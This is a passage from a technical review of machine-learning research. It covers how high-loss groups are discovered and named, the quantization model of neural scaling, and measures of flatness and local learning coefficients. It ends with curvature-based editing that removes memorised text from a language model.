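Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether conclusions like this are correct. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. They then collected new photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for Domino's groups, 49% for those of PlaneSpot,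 a method by Plumb and colleagues, and 35% for random collections of errors. Domino's lead over the random collections was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of their group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The three students who saw the same group agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases. Being able to name a group is therefore poor evidence that the network fails on everything the name covers. The study is small and concerns one detector, but anyone who spots a theme in a list of high-loss tokens faces the same problem.

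*CB-SLICE* (2026) forms slices from named concepts instead of naming the slices afterwards. On Waterbirds, the slices improved when it used only the ten concepts per class most strongly linked to errors. This makes the names less arbitrary, but the method can only name problems that someone thought to include in its list of concepts.

### Skills in discrete units

The search for named groups makes most sense if what a network can learn comes in separate pieces. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that it does. They call the pieces quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a method for adding numbers, and the network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of examples that use the k-th quantum follows a power law:

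pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each example uses one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the example from b to a. Then a network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of about

Lₙ = a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

With α = 1, 61% of examples depend on the first quantum and 0.5% on the eleventh. A network that has learned ten quanta has the high loss b on about 6% of examples, and one that has learned twenty has it on about 3%. The average loss falls smoothly, even though the loss on each example drops in a single step. If this description were complete, high-loss inputs would fall into groups, one for each unlearned quantum, and most of the groups would be small.

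Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that works this way, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the dataset was designed to require separate skills.

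Michaud and colleagues then measured the losses of Pythia language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many, and they suggest that most tokens are polygenic. They acknowledge that the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size. They also acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation than nearly every token depending on many hidden steps.

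### Clustering tokens by gradient

To look for quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on each token and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be large for the same weights. Gradients of (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) point the same way, so their tokens would be grouped together, while (0, 0, 5) is at right angles to both.

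With this method, they used the smallest Pythia model to sort 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. In one cluster, the tokens were different numbers, but each continued a numbered sequence. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for a consistent reason. Some had no clear theme.

However, Michaud and colleagues chose only tokens with a loss below 0.1, because a model that has no mechanism for predicting a token correctly provides no basis for clustering it. Gradient clustering in this form can therefore find only skills the model has. One could instead cluster tokens with a larger model and look for clusters that a smaller model predicts badly, but that would reveal only skills the larger model has learned.

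The sizes of the clusters gave a rough test of the theory. From the way loss falls with model size, Michaud and colleagues expected cluster sizes to fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to their artificial dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of about 0.3 is larger than the gap between −1.24 and −1.08, so the measurement is weak evidence for or against the theory.

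Other tests have been mixed. On the artificial dataset, the theory predicted that a subtask half as common would take twice as long to learn, but it took only about 1.75 times as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports more generally that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper points out that the assumed link between frequency and learning time makes sense only for plain gradient descent with random batches, whereas Michaud and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. It also notes that if frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, the model predicts no power-law improvement with size, contrary to what researchers observe.

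*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model so that size and data together limit how many quanta a network learns. Each quantum requires a minimum number of distinct training tokens that use it, and repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills. If this is right, more training on the same data won't remove a high-loss group whose skill is too rare in that data, but new examples might.

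A deeper objection is that the skills may not be independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization hypothesis usually treats them as separate contributions that add up, and leaves their dependencies largely unexplored. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some require others.

### Why one loss can't name one missing skill

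Suppose that predicting a token takes three skills, and that the loss is 6 if the model has none of them. Skill A lowers the loss by 3, skill B by 2 and skill C by 1. If the loss is 3, the model may lack only A, or it may have A and lack both B and C. Collecting more tokens of the same kind doesn't show which is true, because they would all have a loss of 3 and form a coherent group in either case. Testing the model on tokens that need only A would distinguish the two cases. If the model predicts those tokens well, it has A and lacks B and C.

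The skills may not add up this neatly. If the prediction improves only once the model has all three skills, the loss stays at 6 whether the model lacks one or all of them. For example, a model that can add single digits but can't carry will fail on most long sums. Someone might reasonably name the group "long addition", even though the model already has most of that skill.

### Other reasons for a coherent group

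Even an accurately named group may not show anything the network has failed to learn. Several groups in the Spotlight experiments probably contain a lot of irreducible loss. When a photograph shows a person using a tool, the official label might refer to the person, the task or an object, and no amount of training would let a network work out which one the labeller chose. The gender of a small child may not be visible in a photograph. Wrong labels can also be concentrated in one kind of input, as in the noisy slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues planted. If those labels are in the test data, a better network will have a higher loss on them.

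Rarity, by contrast, is often the reason a skill is missing. But rare groups are also small, and small groups can look bad by chance. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, and someone checks 1,000 groups of ten inputs each. About 13 groups will have an accuracy of 60% or less by chance, and a person who looks only at those 13 will probably find a theme in some of them. The remedy is to write down a description of the theme and then test it on new inputs, as Johnson and colleagues did.

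### Adding the missing data

The best way to test whether a high-loss group marks something the network hasn't learned is to train one copy of the network on extra examples from the group and another on the same number of random examples. If the group's loss falls from 3 to 1.5 in the first copy but only to 2.9 in the second, and the loss on other inputs hardly changes, the network lacked something specific to that group and was able to learn it. If the loss was irreducible, neither copy should improve much on new examples from the group.

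*HiBug2* (2025) includes a small experiment of this kind. It fine-tuned an image model for 20 passes on 20 images that matched one high-error slice. Accuracy on that slice rose significantly, but accuracy on slices that shared no attribute with it fell slightly, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the new images. The improvement was therefore not general. Requiring that only the chosen slice improve would be too strict, since related slices may depend on the same skill.

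The comparison with random data matters because any extra training might help a group on which the network does poorly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) made this comparison on photographs of celebrities and on chest X-rays. In the celebrity photographs, its search had identified blond men as a group with many errors. The paper then added photographs of blond men to one version of the training data and the same number of random photographs to another. It selected the blond men using the dataset's labels for hair colour and sex, not from the discovered group, so the comparison also tests whether the group's name is right. For another group, women with a vintage look, the dataset had no suitable labels, and the added images came from the discovered group. An improvement there would show that the network could learn something from those images, but not that "vintage" describes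 the group.

Loss can also fall without the network learning the skill the group is named after. Suppose the network that calls every Spanish review negative gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, and half of the reviews are positive. Its average loss on them is 1.52. Extra training on Spanish reviews could teach it to give each label a probability of 0.5 whenever it sees Spanish, which would lower the loss to 0.69, but it still could not tell a positive review from a negative one. Only a loss below 0.69 on new reviews would show that it had learned something about what they say, and even that could come from recognising a few common words.

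For language models, recent work often describes weaknesses in words instead of searching through representations for them. *EvalTree* (2025) defines a model's weakness profile as a set of capability descriptions, such as using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. The user sets how strict the profile is, and a stricter setting counts a capability as weak even if the model does fairly well on it. This is sensible for someone trying to improve a model, but it makes the number of weaknesses listed depend partly on the user's threshold.

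*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses a stronger model to read a weaker model's answers and name the skills they lack, such as solving equations. These names then guide the choice or writing of new training questions. The method is meant for models that have already trained so much on similar material that more of it brings little benefit. The paper reports that the models often failed on basic skills such as algebraic computation, and that targeted training addressed these gaps efficiently. This is encouraging evidence that naming skills can help in choosing data. But improvement doesn't show that the named skill was the missing one, because a question about solving equations also exercises arithmetic, reading and the expected answer format. The paper leaves open whether its skills correspond to particular mechanisms inside the model.

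## How are flat and sharp regions of weight space measured?

Researchers measure flatness by keeping the data fixed, changing the weights, and recording how much the loss or the outputs change. The measures differ in how far researchers move the weights and in what they calculate, which may be the steepest direction, an average or a volume. Different measures can give different answers about which of two networks is flatter, even when both networks compute the same function.

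### Curvature from the Hessian

For a network with N weights, the Hessian has N² entries, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion. Programs avoid writing it out by calculating Hessian-vector products. The product of the Hessian H with a direction v is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number, so two calculations of the slope are enough.

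To find the top curvature (the largest eigenvalue), a program starts with a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the sharpest direction, until that component dominates. If the two largest curvatures are 10 and 5, the ratio of the sharpest component to the next doubles with every step. In the two-weight network with s = 1, all four entries of the Hessian at (1, 1) are 1. Multiplying the starting direction (1, 0) by this Hessian gives (1, 1), and multiplying again gives (2, 2), which is twice as long, so the top curvature is 2.

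The trace of the Hessian H is the sum of all the curvatures. A program can estimate it by averaging v·Hv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. At the point (1, 1), v = (1, 1) gives 4 and v = (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 2.

The top curvature describes only one direction out of possibly millions. In the trace, positive and negative curvatures can cancel, so the saddle at (0, 0), with curvatures of −1 and 1, has a trace of zero even though neither direction is flat. Both measures also describe the loss only very close to a point. For example, a loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, just like a constant loss, but rises to 1 at w = 1.

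### The Fisher matrix and K-FAC

The Fisher matrix measures how fast the network's outputs change, rather than its loss. For each input, a program draws an answer from the network's own predicted probabilities, calculates the slope g of the loss on that answer, and averages the products of the entries of g:

F = E[g gᵀ]

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out that this matrix, F, is the Hessian of the KL divergence. If the weights move by a small step v, the KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs is about ½ vᵀFv. The calculation doesn't require labels, and it never gives a negative curvature.

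If we treat the two-weight network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at every perfect solution but can differ from it elsewhere. At the saddle, both Fisher curvatures are zero because small changes to a and b barely change the output ab there. The Fisher matrix therefore can't distinguish a saddle that training can leave from a point where no small step would lower the loss.

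The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes it manageable one layer at a time. On a single example, the slope for a layer's weights is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs x and the slopes u of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. K-FAC averages over the two lists separately:

F for one layer ≈ E[x xᵀ] ⊗ E[u uᵀ]

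The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of the first matrix multiplies every entry of the second. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact Fisher matrix has a trillion entries, while the two factors together have two million. Each curvature in the approximation is the product of one curvature from each factor, so researchers can feasibly list the sharp and flat directions of a large layer and study what the layer stores along them.

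The approximation fails when the sizes of x and u depend on each other. For example, a layer with a single weight might have x² = 4 and u² = 0 on half the examples, and x² = 0 and u² = 4 on the other half. The slope is zero on every example, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4.

The usual form of K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, it gives a curvature of 1 for both a and b, so it finds no flat direction. The real flat direction runs along the curve ab = 1, which involves both layers.

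### Adding noise to the weights

A simpler test is to add random noise to the weights and see how much the loss rises. If the noise on each weight is independent and has a small standard deviation σ, the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. At (1, 1), with σ = 0.1, this estimate is 0.01. Larger noise can also reveal a rise that the Hessian does not predict. For the loss w⁴, noise with σ = 0.1 around w = 0 raises the loss by 0.0003 on average, although the curvature there is zero.

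The average rise in loss mostly reflects the sharp directions. If ten directions out of a million have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have 0.001, the ten sharp directions cause 91% of the rise. Two networks could differ greatly in their other 999,990 directions and still have almost the same average.

### The rescaling objection

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 to using curvature as a measure of flatness, because curvature depends on which of many equivalent settings of the weights the network uses. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites this well-known objection.

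The perfect solutions of the two-weight network with s = 1 are an example. At a = c and b = 1/c, one of the two curvatures is zero, and the other is

c² + 1/c²

This is 2 for c = 1 and 100.01 for c = 10. Choosing c can therefore make a perfect solution look as sharp as we like without changing any prediction. Many practical networks allow the same trick. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function.

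This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer what a network has learned from how flat its surroundings are.

The objection is weaker for networks that went through similar training. When gradient descent takes very small steps in the two-weight network, a² − b² stays constant. It is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so training that starts from two small weights will never end near (10, 0.1). Scherlis and Belrose accept that there are counterexamples but consider the link between flatness and good generalisation (doing well on new data) fairly robust. Curvature also affects training, even where it gives no information about the function the network computes. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable at (10, 0.1) once the learning rate exceeds about 0.02, while at (1, 1) the limit is 1.

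The Fisher matrix has the same problem as the Hessian because the two are equal at these solutions. The K-FAC curvatures change from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100. With fixed noise of σ = 0.1, the average rise in loss increases from 0.01 to 0.5. Making the noise proportional to each weight solves the problem here, because the factor becomes (1 + σz₁)(1 + σz₂), where z₁ and z₂ are random numbers, and no longer depends on c. However, a weight of zero would get no noise, and other changes of coordinates would still affect the result. Cullen and colleagues describe such repairs as limited.

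### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose measure the size of the region in which a network keeps behaving the same way. From the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01, and record the distance r. In N dimensions, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. The region includes only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the cutoff, so in the two-weight network it would leave out most of the curve ab = 1.

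The weights can move any distance in some directions without changing the outputs. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, a few pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them made no difference. Such directions make the ordinary volume of the region where the network's behaviour stays nearly the same infinite. Scherlis and Belrose mostly avoid this problem by weighting the region with the normal distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn. The local volume is then the probability that a random draw from this distribution lands in the region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability as one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The negative logarithm of the volume is the amount of information needed to specify the network's behaviour, so they interpret a smaller volume as a more complex function.

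Estimating a region's volume is hard because a few very long directions can contribute nearly all of it. Suppose an ellipsoidal region in 1,000 dimensions has a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but almost every random direction from its center reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4. A ball of radius 1.4 has a volume about 10^850 times smaller than the region's.

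To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for the oversampling. For large networks, they find these directions from the running averages of squared slopes that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat a larger estimate as a better one. On a small network, the full Hessian was surprisingly bad at finding the long directions, much worse than its diagonal entries alone. They suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not quite line up with the longest directions of the region. They say they don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

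Their main test compared two networks with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10 images. One was trained normally. The other, which they call poisoned, had an extra loss term that encouraged bad predictions on a separate set of images. Both did well on their training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller local volume. The difference in volume showed up even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when its predictions on new images began to get worse.

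This fits the idea that memorising networks occupy smaller regions than networks that have learned a general rule. But the poisoned network also had to learn to be wrong on particular images, which takes information too. Its smaller volume could reflect this extra task as much as memorisation of the training data, so a comparison with networks that overfit without poisoning would be more convincing.

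### Counting all networks with the same loss

Local volume describes the surroundings of one network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, instead estimated how much of the whole weight space belongs to networks with a given training loss and a given test score. They call the logarithm of this volume "entropy", by analogy with physics. Their algorithm moves through weight space and penalises combinations of training loss and test score it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the accumulated penalties show the volume of each one. They limited every weight to a fixed range because otherwise the volumes would be infinite.

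At low training loss, the networks that took up the most volume usually generalised as well as networks trained by gradient descent, or better. One network had 362 weights and learned to recognise digits from 250 images. At a training loss of about 0.04, the test accuracy typical of the largest volume was about 0.76, while gradient descent reached 0.68. The advantage shrank as networks became wider, and on an artificial regression task it disappeared at a width of 1,000 (about a million weights).

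These results support one part of the argument for volume, that most of the space at low training loss can belong to networks that generalise. They also count against a stronger claim, that ordinary training picks low-loss networks in proportion to their volume. If it did, the digit network should have reached 0.76. Scherlis and Belrose also think the stronger claim is probably false for real networks. Since the method measures all networks with the same scores together, it doesn't show whether any one of them lies in a flat region.

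### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

A volume measured at one cutoff depends on both the shape of the region and how steep its sides are. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed as part of Bayesian statistics, looks instead at how quickly the volume shrinks as the cutoff falls. "Singular" refers to models in which different weights can give the same function. In the form given by Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε is

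V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε approaches 0

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. C is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases, where the logarithm drops out. A lower LLC means the region shrinks more slowly and the minimum is more degenerate.

The losses w² and w⁴ both have their minimum at w = 0. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, w can range from −0.01 to 0.01 under w², an interval 0.02 wide, and from −0.1 to 0.1 under w⁴, an interval 0.2 wide. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. The widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so the local learning coefficients (LLCs) are 1/2 and 1/4.

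When every curvature at a minimum is positive, the LLC is d/2, where d is the number of weights, and the curvatures affect only C. If any curvature is zero, the usual volume formula fails because it divides by the square root of the product of all the curvatures, but the LLC still exists.

The LLC doesn't depend on C, so it doesn't measure steepness. The losses 100w² and 0.01w² both have an LLC of 1/2, though the second is far flatter. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval for 0.01w² is 0.2 wide, the same as for w⁴. Distinguishing a shallow bowl from a degenerate one therefore requires measuring the width at several tolerances.

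The rescaling objection does not apply to the LLC. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a narrow strip around the curve ab = 1. The strip's width shrinks as the square root of the tolerance, and changing c affects only the constant factor, so the LLC is 1/2 at every point on the curve. Cullen and colleagues interpret twice the LLC (2λ) as an effective number of parameters, which is 1 here because only the product ab matters.

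They also derived a formula for certain networks with d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units that square their inputs. Under technical conditions, and if K is not too large, the LLC at a typical perfect solution is

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

Each hidden unit has d + p weights, and rescaling makes one direction among them degenerate. With 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units, the network has 210 weights and an LLC of 100, compared with 105 if no direction were degenerate. Rescaling therefore lowers the LLC only slightly, so a much lower LLC must come from another redundancy, such as hidden units that do nothing or duplicate each other.

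The LLC also has a role in Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one. With n training examples, the low-loss region with the most probability is the one with the lowest free energy, which is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose one region has an LLC of 20 and another has an LLC of 50 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. In theory, the first region is more probable up to about 31,000 examples. Beyond that, the second is more probable because its lower loss outweighs its higher LLC. When the losses are equal, the region with the lower LLC eventually becomes more probable, which is why Cullen and colleagues expect a general solution to become more probable than one based on memorisation.

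### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Calculating an LLC exactly is infeasible for most networks, so researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights wander randomly near the trained values. Let K be the rise in loss above the minimum. The volume grows as K^λ, so the amount of weight space at a particular rise is proportional to K^(λ−1). A sampler then visits each setting in proportion to exp(−tK), where t controls how strongly it favours low loss. Under these two effects, the average rise is λ/t, which gives the estimate

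λ̂ = t × (average sampled loss − loss at the trained weights)

A common choice is t = n/log n. For 10,000 examples, t is 1,086, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 10.9.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Each of its steps is

new θ = θ − ηtg − η(θ − θ₀)/h² + √(2η) ξ

The first change follows the slope g, calculated on a small batch of data. The next pulls the weights back towards their trained values θ₀, and the last adds random noise ξ. The user chooses the step size η, the distance h from θ₀ within which the pull keeps the sampler, t, the batch size and the number of steps.

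Each choice can distort the estimate. If the pull is too strong, the weights hardly move and the estimate is too low. If it is too weak, the sampler may move to a region with lower loss, and the estimate can even become negative. Steps that are too large spread the samples too widely. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) reports estimates for the loss u², whose LLC is 0.5, of 0.528 with one step size and 0.555 with a step twice as large.

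The estimate can therefore fail the rescaling test even though the true LLC passes. Suppose ηt is 0.05 in the two-weight network. At (1, 1), each step moves the sampler a tenth of the way to the curve of solutions. At (10, 0.1), the same settings make the sampler overshoot the curve and land about four times as far away on the other side, so its samples can't give a sensible average.

Hitchcock and Hoogland looked for a guarantee that SGLD samples correctly from the loss landscapes of neural networks and found none. Existing proofs typically assume that the slope grows at most linearly with distance. This assumption fails even for the two-weight network, because its loss contains the term a²b², so the slope can grow as the cube of the distance. They therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had recently worked out the exact LLCs. A version of SGLD that adjusts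 the step for each weight according to recent slopes estimated these values most accurately, and it worked on networks with up to about 100 million weights. This is good evidence that sampling can recover real information about degeneracy. Its accuracy on nonlinear networks is still an open question, because the exact LLCs of most of them are unknown.

Cai deals with two further problems with measuring the LLC partway through training. The network is usually not at a minimum then, so the loss at the current weights is a poor baseline. Even a loss with constant slope and no curvature gives a nonzero estimate, −t²h²|g|². For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimate after one pass through the data was −3,161 with the current loss as the baseline, 235 with the lowest sampled loss, and 4,323 with the lowest loss sampled at the end of training.

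Using the variance of the sampled loss avoids this problem because the variance doesn't depend on a baseline. For an ideal sample it equals λ/t², so multiplying by t² gives the LLC. But losses measured on small batches also vary because each batch contains different examples, and multiplying by t² magnifies that variation. Cai measured the loss of the same weights on several batches and subtracted the variation between them. In the test on u², this correction reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

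On the digit networks, the correction reversed the trend. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected figure fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected figure rose from 180 to 228. This happened in all five networks that Cai trained. A published curve of LLC estimates could therefore show the wrong trend because of batch noise alone. The corrected figure is still not a true LLC, as Cai says, since it depends on h and includes an effect of the slope. The experiment also covers only one type of network.

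Local volume and the LLC should give the same rate at which a region shrinks as the cutoff ε decreases, but Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as if no direction were degenerate. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence or weighted the volume by a normal distribution. The estimator may also contribute, because almost every random direction has some sharp components, so the distance to the region's edge along it shrinks as √ε even if a few rare directions are flat.

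### Does the theory's limit describe real networks?

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the mathematics of singular learning theory but doubts that it explains what these estimates measure in practice. The theory describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. Real networks have so many weights that, in the worst case, the theory's formula could require an exponentially large amount of data to become accurate.

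He also argues that exact degeneracy is fragile. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has slightly positive curvature at zero, so its true LLC, which is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, is 1/2. But the w² term matters only when the tolerance is around 0.00000001 or less. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is almost exactly 0.2 wide, as for w⁴ alone, and sampling with t = 1,000 would give an estimate of about 1/4. Small imperfections in a network's solution could similarly make practical estimates differ from the true LLC.

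In one of Vaintrob's two examples from learning problems, a network learns modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He cites a mean-field analysis, which treats each hidden unit's weights as an independent draw from a shared distribution. The analysis matched experiments, but its leading term comes from that distribution, not from the region around any degenerate point.

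His other example approximates a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix has components of different strengths, and singular learning theory requires some to be exactly zero and the rest to be clearly larger. In trained networks, he says, the strength of the i-th component falls off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth component has 16% of the strength of the first, and the ten-thousandth still has 2.5%. There is no natural cutoff below which components can be treated as zero, and he reports that the theory's prediction fails for any choice of cutoff. However, he leaves out much of the calculation and admits that this problem may not represent learning in general.

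Defenders of the theory reply that scientists often apply formulas derived for infinite limits to finite systems, and that only experiments can show where they work. That is a fair reason to try the theory, but it doesn't answer the worry that the terms it leaves out may be larger than the ones it keeps. The discussion of *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* includes a more specific reply, which cites work by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet on how LLC estimates depend on an effective loss function. In the example above, the effective loss would be w⁴, the shape that sampling can detect.

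Noise in training might also make exact degeneracy unnecessary. According to *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), some differences in loss are too small to stand out from the noise of small batches, so gradient descent behaves as if the region were degenerate even if it isn't. A related worry is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas real networks train by gradient descent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue in *Almost Bayesian* that if the weights settle late in training, with reasonable settings, they settle into the Bayesian distribution, modified to account for how easily training can reach each part of weight space.

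Vaintrob's objection seems right about what an LLC estimate means, but the estimates can still be useful. He praises several experiments that use them, though he would describe the results in thermodynamic terms. An estimate reported with its values of t and h describes how the loss responds to noise at that scale. Calling it the network's LLC requires an argument that the scale is small enough, and nobody has yet provided one for large networks.

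### The measures compared

The third column shows what happens in the two-weight network when the weights change from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), which leaves the function the same. Local volume appears twice because the result depends on the measure used over the region. Under a uniform measure, the stretch in a and the shrinkage in b cancel. They would not cancel for a hidden unit with different numbers of incoming and outgoing weights.

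| Measure | What it reports | Effect of rescaling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian curvature | Sharpest direction | 2 becomes 100.01 | Ignores all other directions |
| Hessian trace | Sum of curvatures | 2 becomes 100.01 | Positive and negative values cancel |
| Fisher matrix | How fast outputs change | Top value changes from 2 to 100.01 | Can't distinguish some saddles from flat regions |
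| K-FAC | Approximate Fisher matrix for each layer | 1 and 1 become 0.01 and 100 | Misses flat directions that span layers |
| Random noise, σ = 0.1 | Average rise in loss | 0.01 becomes 0.5; no change if noise is proportional to weights | Sharp directions dominate |
| Local volume, normal weighting | Chance of drawing similar behaviour at random | Falls sharply | Accuracy of estimates unknown |
| Local volume, uniform weighting | Size of the region with similar behaviour | No change here | Can be infinite |
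| Entropy | Volume of all networks with given scores | Does not apply to a single network | Too slow for large networks |
| LLC | How fast the low-loss region shrinks | Stays at 1/2 | Estimates depend on sampling settings |

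## What do the flat and sharp directions of a trained network store?

Measuring curvature shows which directions in weight space are sharp or flat, but not what the network uses them for. To find out, researchers compare the sharp directions with known structure in the data, or remove the flat ones and test what the network can no longer do. Sharp directions mostly seem to store features that many examples share. Flat directions are harder to interpret because some support memorised text or rare facts and others support nothing.

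### Classes and the sharpest directions

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun and Evci, 2017) found that in small classifiers, the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss, form a bulk near zero and a few much larger outliers. Adding weights to a network without changing the data only scaled the bulk. Changing the data, for example by adding clusters or making them harder to separate, affected only the outliers.

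The number of outliers often equaled the number of classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) points out that these early networks had only thousands of weights, so the pattern might not hold in practical ones. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), Papyan reports the same pattern in networks with tens of millions of weights and traces the outliers to the logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. He could predict the sizes of the outliers by averaging the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights, without calculating any eigenvalues.

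A simplified example shows how averaging can produce outliers. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 examples each. The slope for each example has a part of size 3 in a direction shared by its class and a part of size 4 in a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular. If the curvature along a direction is the average squared slope, each class direction has a curvature of about 0.9, because a tenth of the examples contribute 9 each. Each individual direction has a curvature of about 0.016, because one example in a thousand contributes 16. This produces ten outliers and a bulk of nearly a thousand small curvatures, even though the individual part of every slope is larger than the shared part.

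This is good evidence that the sharpest directions of a classifier reflect distinctions that many examples share. But the number of outliers only approximately matches the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) notes that published plots occasionally suggest a second, smaller bulk beyond the main one. Counting outliers is also of little use for finding out what the network has learned, because the people who labelled the data already knew the number of classes.

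### Removing flat directions from a language model

A large network has far too many flat directions to examine one at a time. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed them in bulk in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and publicly available training data. They edited its MLP layers, which process each token separately, but not its attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

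They first ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and used K-FAC to approximate the curvature of each weight matrix W. Every pair of a K-FAC input direction vⱼ and output direction uᵢ defines one component of the matrix:

strength = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ, curvature = λᵢμⱼ

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the curvatures of the output and input directions. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the strength of the rest to zero. For example, if the output curvatures are 3 and 1 and the input curvatures are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest makes up 60% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature removes the other three.

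Merullo and colleagues used this 60% threshold on two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. To find memorised text, they gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it predicted the next 48 exactly. They also collected historical quotations that the model completed word for word. They compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet takes a list of sequences to forget and learns which weights to switch off. Singular-value pruning splits a matrix into components and removes those that amplify their inputs least, without using any data.

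| Model | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value pruning | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

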